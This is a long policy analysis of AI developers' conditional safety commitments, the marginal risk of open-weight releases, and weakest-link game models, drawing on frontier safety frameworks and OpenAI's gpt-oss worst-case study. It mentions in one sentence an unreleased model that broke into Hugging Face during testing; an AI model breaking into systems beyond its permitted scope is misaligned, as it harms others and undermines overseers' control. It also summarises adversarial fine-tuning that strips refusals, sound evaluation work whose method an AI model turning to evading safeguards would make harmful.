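When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that clear evidence of a dangerous capability would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. These results did not show that the risk was high, but Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that it was low. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments moved slowly, and some safeguards planned for later models looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national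 security agencies.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the new policy by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the old version also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers the end of the implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new policy.

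### What Anthropic still promises unconditionally

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 has four thresholds:

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones, including filters, access controls, regular attempts to break the safeguards, and security measures | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
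| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend equally strong protections to more uses, and share the main threats and possible responses with policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, how Anthropic monitors them, and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not do this |
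| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and publish an externally reviewed risk report | Make a strong argument that even state-backed users and malicious insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic's firmest promise is to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, letting staff report violations anonymously, and having outsiders check about once a year whether it has followed its procedures.

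Many of the plans for automated research come from a separate roadmap, whose targets Anthropic describes as public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic has met at least one of these targets early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it finished work on an in-house method for finding ways around its weapons filters, which it had planned to finish in January 2027.

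The more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, are now only recommendations. Williams and Freund note that the company itself had committed to that level of security under its old policy.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if others do it too, or if some other condition holds. Anthropic makes three of them in an appendix to the policy. The first two concern models that reach the automated-research threshold:

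- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

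These promises to delay apply when Anthropic is well ahead or when everybody in the race is careful. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with one careless competitor, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Under weakest-link reasoning, Anthropic should not make that promise, because the careless competitor would undo the benefit of the delay.

The old policy was conditional as well. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to relax its initially strong safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

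The starting point matters most when developers know little about one another. Suppose two developers would each adopt strong safeguards if the other did. If each promises to keep strong safeguards until it sees the other drop them, both start with them and have no reason to change. If they are just as willing to cooperate but each promises to adopt safeguards only after seeing strong evidence that the other has, both may wait indefinitely. A developer making a conditional promise about open weights would therefore do better to say "we will withhold until somebody else releases" than "we will withhold once everybody else does".

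### Applying the argument to open weights

Anthropic's policy concerns frontier developers (those building the most advanced models) in general, so applying it to open weights is an inference. One half of the argument applies well, because if anyone can download the least protected model, other developers' safeguards do little to stop a determined misuser.

The other half applies less well to withholding weights. A developer that stops training may fall behind and lose its influence over safety, but one that only withholds its weights can keep training, doing safety research and selling access. A leading company therefore gives up much less by withholding weights than by pausing.

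Anthropic's recommendations would also affect open-weight models differently from hosted ones. The developer of a hosted model can argue that its filters and security make a dangerous capability safe enough. The developer of an open-weight model would have to show that the model is not dangerous even without these protections, because users can remove the safeguards and security cannot protect weights that are already public. If every developer followed the recommendations, only the most dangerous open-weight releases would have to stop.

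Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that such a ban would not reduce misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

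Amodei proposed three measures instead. The first two are restricting sales of advanced chips to China and cracking down on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both are meant mainly to keep authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States. The third is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as intended. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

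Amodei admits that such testing would have to be global to be effective, and that would require even the Chinese Communist Party to agree. The weakest-link argument leads to the same conclusion, because an American testing law would do little to prevent misuse if a capable developer elsewhere could publish an untested model. Amodei thinks some cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

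### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks of governments

Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They worried mainly about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control it. The statement is therefore about the speed of development and, like Anthropic's policy, applies to open weights only by analogy.

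The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Their reason, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Experts told Nolan that companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

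Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without giving society a proper chance to deliberate. It thought a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI instead argued that month that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should have the final say over rules and safeguards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

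Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma and mentions the fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap. If this is a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would need penalties, whereas in an assurance game reliable monitoring of one another might be enough. The tools the signatories want could help in both cases, but only if someone is willing to use them against a company that refuses to cooperate.

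### The argument step by step

Nobody quoted here sets out the full argument for open weights, but it can be put together as follows:

1. Nobody can recall published weights or keep safeguards on every copy. (Empirical, and well established.)
2. Misusers will choose the least protected model that is good enough for their purpose. (Empirical.)
3. So the help available to misusers depends on the least cautious capable developer. (Follows from 1 and 2.)
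4. At least one capable developer will publish a dangerous model unless others persuade, pay or compel it not to. (Empirical, and a forecast.)
5. A developer that holds back alone loses something worth keeping, such as income or influence over safety. (Empirical.)
6. A developer should not commit itself to a costly measure that protects hardly anyone. (A value judgment.)

On this view, a careful developer should make its restraint conditional and put most of its effort into agreements or laws that bind every capable developer.

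The argument depends most on its second and fourth premises. If many misusers would struggle to switch models, a single developer's restraint protects people from them. Enforcement is unnecessary if every capable developer would hold back for its own reasons.

The sixth premise is open to a moral objection. Most people would think it wrong to sell a gun to someone planning a murder, even if another shop would sell one. On this view, a developer should not publish a model it believes to be dangerous, whatever its rivals do. Someone who accepts this can still agree that the developer's refusal won't make the public much safer.

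The binding rules that developers are urged to seek will also help only if they reach the least cautious developer. If they cannot, the argument gives no reason to expect either restraint or enforcement to work.

### If everyone waits for everyone else

The most obvious objection is that this reasoning gives every developer an excuse to release, since each can say it would hold back if the others did. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change to justify weakening their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return. They also think an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted collective action. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment would not have the same effect.

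Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better to be honest about that than to leave in place a promise nobody will honour. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a comparison with its competitors, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation, if it goes ahead in a high-risk situation partly because other companies' models are dangerous too. If that reasoning plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

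Another reply is that a company can set an example without promising to make sacrifices alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". If a company's reputation for a responsible practice attracts talented staff, competitors have a reason to copy the practice. There is some evidence for this, as Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a major release, so this success is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy more demanding forms of restraint.

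Anthropic went further in November 2026. It delayed the start of training for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay was six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial, and the company moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is in tension with the claim that no company can slow down alone without hurting its business, at least for short periods. But a share price on one day is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a release for good.

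A company that argues collective action is the real problem should be pushing hard for regulation. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required, though they acknowledged the difficult political climate. Karnofsky had written that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Amodei has since proposed principles for a law, including risk assessments, testing, audits and limits on the speed of development. But Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was clearly better than passing nothing.

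### Checking whether others have kept their promises

A conditional promise is of little use if nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell which of its three scenarios applies, and will have to use its judgment. It has also warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

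The main answer so far is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Amodei presents this as a step one company can take alone. Common limits on the pace of AI would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, and then an attempt to include authoritarian governments.

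Promises about open weights are easier to check in one respect, because a developer cannot publish a model secretly and still attract users. Other developers would soon know that somebody had broken an agreement, but it would be too late to undo the release. Inspectors would therefore have to find out about a planned release and test the model before publication, which would require the cooperation of the developer that others trust least.

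### Who gains from the rules

Companies that sell access to closed models compete with developers that give theirs away, so they have a commercial interest in rules that restrict open weights. Amodei replies that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but this has never been the goal. Anthropic wants the same tests for open and closed models.

Using the same test for all models could still favor closed ones. If two models have the same dangerous capability, the closed one might pass because of its filters while the open one fails. That difference may be justified on safety grounds, but it would still bring closed-model companies more customers. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, many of which publish their weights.

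A commercial motive is a good reason not to let AI companies write the rules, but it does not make the weakest-link argument wrong. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. This objection to Anthropic's influence over the rules strengthens the case for outside enforcement. An independent regulator could set the capability level at which testing becomes compulsory, and could fail Anthropic's models as well as its rivals'.

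## The view that a further release adds little once comparable weights exist

Anthropic used weakest-link reasoning to explain why it would not promise to pause alone. A developer that wants to publish its weights can use the same reasoning to argue that if withholding a model protects nobody because misusers already have a similar one, publishing it should add no danger. Publishing would also give researchers, small firms and public bodies a model they can run and adapt themselves.

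Such a developer has to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it works less well for judging a long series of them.

### What the argument needs

Let *H* be the hazard of the most dangerous model that misusers can already obtain, on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, and *h* the hazard of a new one. Under the minimum rule, publishing the new model raises the hazard everyone faces by

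max(0, *h* − *H*)

Suppose *H* is 0.60. A new model with a hazard of 0.55 adds nothing, one at 0.63 adds 0.03, and one at 0.90 adds 0.30. If a model adds nothing, any benefit justifies releasing it. The developer then has to show only that its model is no more hazardous than what people can already download, rather than that it is safe.

The argument holds only if misusers find the existing model about as useful as the new one and the existing model stays available. Open weights meet the second condition well because nobody can withdraw them. A closed model is a weaker precedent because its developer can still tighten the filters or shut it down.

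Defenders of the argument also have to count benefits the same way as risks. If the new model gives a misuser nothing that the old one didn't, it may not give a researcher much either. The best reply is that equally dangerous models can still differ in ways that matter to honest users, such as price, language, licence or country of origin. Meta, for example, released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 in an American market that closed models increasingly dominate (Fortune, 2026). A company that does not want to depend on a Chinese model might value an American alternative even if the two have identical scores. But the developer then needs evidence of that particular benefit, beyond general praise for openness.

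### Where the idea came from

Early work on marginal risk used a slightly different comparison. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others that recommended comparing open models with closed models or earlier technologies. This was meant to stop people from blaming open weights for harms that a search engine or a closed chatbot already made possible.

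Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a procedure with six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences against it.
4. Present evidence of what releasing the weights adds.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

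Kapoor and colleagues found that research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse was insufficient to establish the marginal risk, and that people who disagreed about the danger had often looked at different steps. For instance, someone who shows that a model gives accurate answers about a pathogen has addressed the fourth step, but perhaps not whether the same answers were already in a textbook. The lack of sufficient research doesn't show that the risk is low, but it gives anyone who wants restrictions a reason to produce better evidence.

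In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach in a report to President Biden on models with widely available weights. It weighed the models' marginal risks and benefits and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. The NTIA recognised restricting releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but Zhang points out that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it.

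Since then, the comparison has increasingly been with other open-weight models. That changes the answer, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 60 on a test of how much it would help a novice with a dangerous task:

| Baseline | Score | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A novice with a search engine | 30 | 30 |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards bypassed | 62 | Nothing |
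| The best existing open-weight model | 58 | 2 |

All three comparisons are correct. The first is relevant to whether AI has made the task easier, and the last is relevant to whether this release will make it easier. A company that reports only one can make the same model look alarming or harmless, depending on which it chooses.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The most thorough published attempt to measure the marginal risk of an open-weight release is probably *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss-120b by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues. Developers had usually tested whether an open-weight model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues considered this inadequate because an attacker can train the refusals away. They therefore fine-tuned the model as a capable attacker might, to comply with harmful requests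 and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It did not release the altered versions of gpt-oss. It left AI self-improvement, the third danger it tracks, out of the study because gpt-oss was not close to the relevant threshold.

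Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. The biology results were as follows:

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
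|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

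The fine-tuned model did very well on written questions but was worse than human experts at debugging protocols. The SecureBio comparison did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after it was complete.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning achieved little. On hacking puzzles of professional difficulty, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. None of the models broke into simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures were general ones that extra training in hacking did little to fix, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts in private, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

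As a precaution, OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in the original training. This made no visible difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without the reduction. The UK AI Security Institute's more encouraging results came from trying to remove hazardous material altogether, so the two findings are compatible.

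OpenAI would be unable to intervene after the release, so it gave more weight than before to how gpt-oss compared with existing models. The study concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what was already available. That conclusion contributed to the decision to publish, though OpenAI's full process also considers threats and safeguards.

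### How much the study supports the argument

In one respect, the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the other open-weight models, and so underestimated the worst they could do. When OpenAI compared the released version of gpt-oss, without browsing, another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. This makes it more believable that gpt-oss added little.

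In other respects the study may have underestimated the danger. The extra training data was limited and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. The tools given to the model were simple, and attackers might have done better with more elaborate ones. A model could also add risk without scoring higher on tests if it is easier to run, easier to fine-tune or less prone to making things up.

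A more important limitation is that OpenAI had two reasons to think the release acceptable. The model was below OpenAI's threshold for high capability, and it was not much better than its rivals. The study therefore does not show whether the existence of comparable rivals would be enough to justify releasing a model above the threshold. That situation was already foreseeable, since OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as highly capable in biology, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach the threshold if progress continued.

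The cybersecurity results are also out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's new model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 models failed to get through even a simple simulated network unaided. A developer considering a release now would have to repeat the comparison with current models.

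### What companies may do when a rival is less careful

Some companies' safety frameworks allow them to take rivals' behaviour into account. These provisions apply to both closed and open models, and they differ in what the company must establish and whether it must tell anyone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most explicit version of this view. If another leading developer develops or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

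Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. It may not last, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing and another came close to a critical level of hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds when it assessed Astra in September.

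Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists a rival's release as one of several factors Google may consider when deciding whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable. If another company's public model has reached the same capability level with less effective protections, Google's own deployment is less likely to add much risk. Google may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if similar models are less well protected, or if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks.

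Google explicitly reasons in terms of collective action. The framework describes the safety and security of frontier models as a global public good. Google DeepMind (2025) had already argued that one company's security measures lose much of their value to society unless others adopt them too.

Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, Meta starts by selecting a "reference class" of comparable models, including models from other companies. It tests them to anticipate its own model's risks and the safeguards it might need, and includes the results in the report it publishes with each frontier release.

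Meta has also changed its threshold. In its February 2025 framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat, which no model does if another can provide the same help. The test is now whether the model would "substantially contribute" to the threat. Two equally capable models can both do that, so a rival's release is now a weaker reason to conclude that Meta's own model falls below the threshold.

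| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| When rivals' models matter | A rival has a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | A public model has similar capabilities and weaker protections | Routinely, as a reference class |
| Evidence | Rigorous confirmation, plus a judgment that overall risk will not meaningfully rise | Part of the assessment of remaining risk, with a detailed safety argument at critical capability levels | Meta's own tests of comparable models |
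| Possible effect | Lower required safeguards, but still above the rival's | Acceptance of the remaining risk, or of weaker security | Different expectations about risks, tests and safeguards |
| Public notice | The company must acknowledge the change | The provision itself requires no announcement | Comparison results appear in the release report |

OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether existing safeguards are sufficient. This route is less visible because the special duty to acknowledge a change does not apply, although OpenAI promises in general to publish the reasoning behind major deployments.

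Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help them comply with the AI Act, a developer can do less outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The comparison is with a model that already counts as safe, whereas the American companies' provisions concern rivals that are not safe enough. The code applies to open and closed models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that the code encourages releasers to concentrate on precautions and documentation before release, because misuse is so difficult to monitor afterwards.

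OpenAI's clause would be hard to use for an open-weight release. If a rival had published a highly dangerous model with no effective safeguards and OpenAI then published a similar one, users could strip the safeguards from OpenAI's model, so OpenAI could hardly claim to be more protective. Removing dangerous knowledge during training might make a difference, but would make the model less capable in that area. The clause fits a hosted model better because its developer can relax some filters and keep others.

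Even for hosted models, matching a careless rival limits the benefit if that rival later becomes more careful. In the earlier example, four developers have a caution score of 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.1. If the four relax to 0.2, the minimum is still 0.1. But if somebody then persuades the fifth developer to improve to 0.5, the minimum rises only to 0.2, when it would have risen to 0.5 if the others had stayed careful.

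### How small additions accumulate

A rule that allows each release to add only a little risk can still permit a large increase over time. This is often called the ratchet objection, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next, and the baseline never comes back down. Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of risk without any obvious jump.

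Suppose a developer may publish a model if it increases the risk by no more than 5% over what is already available. After *n* releases that each use the full allowance, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times the original:

| Number of releases | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

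Every developer in the table followed the rule, and the risk still more than doubled. The percentages are hypothetical, but the gpt-oss study shows how this could happen in practice. It treated an advantage of about 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek's model as a small addition. Five releases, each 4 points better than the last, would add 20 points.

Under the strictest reading of the minimum rule, successive releases do not ratchet up the risk, because a model no more hazardous than an existing one adds none, however many such models are released. The risk can ratchet up if slightly more hazardous models are also allowed, and in practice these are difficult to exclude. Some of OpenAI's results were uncertain by several percentage points, so a developer could sincerely report no measurable increase when there had been a small one.

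The ratchet also makes releases more like the smoke in Pareto's example than the dykes in Hirshleifer's. Each developer adds a little to a total that affects everyone and can truthfully say that its own share is minor, so the ordinary free-rider problem returns.

A developer that counts only the 5% its own release adds may also be overlooking its effect on later releases. Suppose four releases have taken place and the fifth developer holds back. The sixth developer's model is 5% riskier than the fifth developer's but 10.25% riskier than the fourth's, so releasing it would now break the rule. Holding back has therefore blocked two releases instead of one, at least until somebody publishes a model in between. If the fifth developer had gone ahead, the rule would have allowed the sixth release too. Restraint has this effect only if later developers follow the same rule.

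A good reply to the ratchet objection is that defences can improve too, so a series of releases need not make the world more dangerous. Suppose each release raises the expected harm by 5%. If better defences cut it by 5% between releases, the harm after ten releases is about 2.5% lower than at the start. If they cut it by only 2% each time, the harm is about 33% higher. A developer relying on this reply should show that the relevant defences are improving fast enough, because some dangers may have no equivalent of a software patch.

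### Fixing the baseline

One way to keep each release from raising the baseline for the next is to measure every model against the same starting point. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already do this when they define dangerous capabilities. OpenAI asks whether a model would meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures the additional harm from misuse against a world without generative AI.

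Under a fixed baseline, developers compare every release with the original level of risk, so successive increases count toward the same limit. If the limit is 5% above the original level, a second 5% increase brings the total to 10.25% and exceeds it. Developers also no longer have to agree on which rival's model to compare against, a difficulty Zhang identifies with marginal risk.

But a fixed baseline gets further from the actual risk each year. Suppose the original risk was 100, existing open-weight models have raised it to 150, and a new model would raise it to 151. Releasing the new model would put the risk 51% above the baseline, yet withholding it would reduce the actual risk by less than 1%. Defenders of the marginal-risk argument are right that a strict rule would deny people the model's benefits to prevent harm that other models have already made possible.

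OpenAI and Google DeepMind deal with the difficulty by using both kinds of baseline. A fixed baseline determines whether a model is dangerous enough to need special precautions, and a comparison with current models can then affect how strong those precautions must be. This is reasonable for a single decision, but the ratchet remains because the moving comparison can still affect what the company decides to do.

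A limit on the total increase in risk would be stricter. If society accepted a 20% rise in some risk, every release would use up part of that allowance. Somebody would have to decide who gets to use it, and the first developers to publish would have an advantage. No company can run such a scheme alone, so this version of the marginal-risk approach would need the outside enforcement its defenders had hoped to avoid.

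### When releasers cite one another

The comparison can also become circular. Suppose one developer publishes a model with a hazard of 0.50. A second developer publishes one at 0.52, citing the first model as precedent, and the first developer responds with one at 0.54, citing the second. After ten such increases the hazard has reached 0.70, although neither developer ever added more than 0.02 at a time.

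The problem gets worse if developers count models that do not exist yet. Two companies might each publish because they expect the other to do so soon. Both forecasts will then look correct, even if the companies would have waited had they talked first. This is the assurance game again, but here each company can justify its release by arguing that it adds little marginal risk. OpenAI's clause has a mild form of this problem because it covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, though its requirement of rigorous confirmation makes it harder to rely on a rumour.

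Developers of open and closed models can use each other's models as a baseline in the same way. An open-weight developer may argue that its model is no more capable than a closed one already on sale, ignoring the closed model's safeguards. The closed model's developer may then relax those safeguards on the grounds that an equally capable model is available without them, ignoring how recently the open model appeared. Google's provision requires no announcement, so outsiders would find this second step hard to notice.

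Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks can be managed, and not because of precedent or commercial pressure. Developers could then no longer justify a release by pointing to earlier ones, because no number of similar releases would count as evidence of safety. The rule would also forbid some releases that add no danger. A developer that withheld such a release would give up real benefits for a principle that its rivals may not share.

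A less demanding remedy is to improve the comparisons. Developers could count only models that are already public, test them under the same conditions as their own, and report the increase since a fixed date as well as since the last release. One obstacle is the amount of work this takes. OpenAI did not have the capacity to fine-tune every model it compared with gpt-oss, and a smaller company would have even less. An independent evaluator could do the work once and publish a common baseline, so that developers would no longer choose which models to compare their own against.

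## The view that one developer's restraint still buys time

A developer can do some good by holding back alone, although it may also deprive defenders of a tool they need. Not all misusers find the most dangerous model, so precautions on the other models still stop some of them. Rivals also tend to take some months to release a comparable model, and defenders may be able to use that time. These are good reasons to doubt the strict minimum rule, which implies that a careful developer could abandon its precautions without making anyone less safe, as long as a rival was already just as careless.

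### A softer version of the minimum

The minimum rule assumes that every misuser can find, run and use the most dangerous model available. In practice, some people lack the hardware for it, and others only ever try the model they already have. A weaker-link rule allows for this, because the lowest contribution counts most but the others still count. Cornes and Hartley use a general formula for such rules:

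*G* = (*b*₁*g*₁ʳ + *b*₂*g*₂ʳ + … + *b*ₙ*g*ₙʳ)^(1/*r*)

Each *b*ᵢ is the weight on one contribution, and *r* determines how far the low contributions dominate. If every weight is 1/*n*, the result is a generalised mean. With *r* = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as *r* becomes more negative it approaches the minimum. Setting *r* = −1 gives the harmonic mean:

*G* = *n* / (1/*g*₁ + 1/*g*₂ + … + 1/*g*ₙ)

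In the earlier example, four developers have a caution score of 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.1. The harmonic mean is 5/14.44, or 0.35. If one of the careful developers drops to 0.1, the mean falls to 5/23.33, or 0.21. The minimum is 0.1 in both cases.

| Rule | One developer at 0.1 | Two developers at 0.1 | Safety lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (*r* = 1) | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Harmonic mean (*r* = −1) | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
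| *r* = −5 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The harmonic mean is only an illustration. The more easily misusers can switch between models, the closer the right rule is to the minimum.

Under a weaker-link rule, unlike in the release game, a developer gains something by withholding even after a rival has released. Suppose a developer values complete safety at *B*, and partial safety in proportion. In the harmonic case, if one rival scores 0.1 and the other three score 0.9, the developer would lose 0.13*B* by dropping from 0.9 to 0.1, so it should stay careful if that costs it less than 13% of *B*. This threshold would be about 55% if all four rivals scored 0.9, and only about 2% if all four scored 0.1. It is also about 2% with one careless rival and *r* = −5.

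The careless developer still matters most. In the harmonic case, a small increase in its caution improves safety 81 times as much as the same increase by one of the four careful developers. But if its caution rose from 0.1 to 0.5, extra caution from the other four would become about five times as effective. Cornes and Hartley show that when *r* is negative enough, this effect outweighs the temptation to relax as the overall level of safety rises, so players contribute more when others do.

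### What a few months are worth

Suppose a leading developer's new model would let people who misuse it do 10 more units of harm a month than they can with existing public models, and a rival will release an equivalent model five months later. By holding back, the leader prevents 50 units of harm. In general, restraint prevents *h* × *L* units of harm, where *h* is the extra harm per month and *L* is the number of months until the rival's release.

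Restraint prevents harm again with each new generation. If a new generation appears every year and the rival always follows after five months, misusers have the latest generation for only seven months out of twelve, and four years of restraint prevent 200 units of harm.

*L* depends on who holds back. Suppose one developer could publish now, another in two months and a third in five. If only the leader holds back, the first release is delayed by two months. If only the second developer does, there is no delay, because the leader has already published. If both do, the delay is five months. Developers close behind a leader that releases its weights can therefore add little delay by acting alone.

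Delay may also postpone harm without preventing it, so it is valuable mainly if somebody uses the extra time. Suppose defences against the new model take 12 months to build, and misusers do 10 units of harm in each month that they have the model before the defences are ready. If defenders start work as soon as the leader demonstrates the capability, an immediate release causes 120 units of harm and a release five months later causes 70. If defenders start only when the attacks begin, the total is 120 in both cases.

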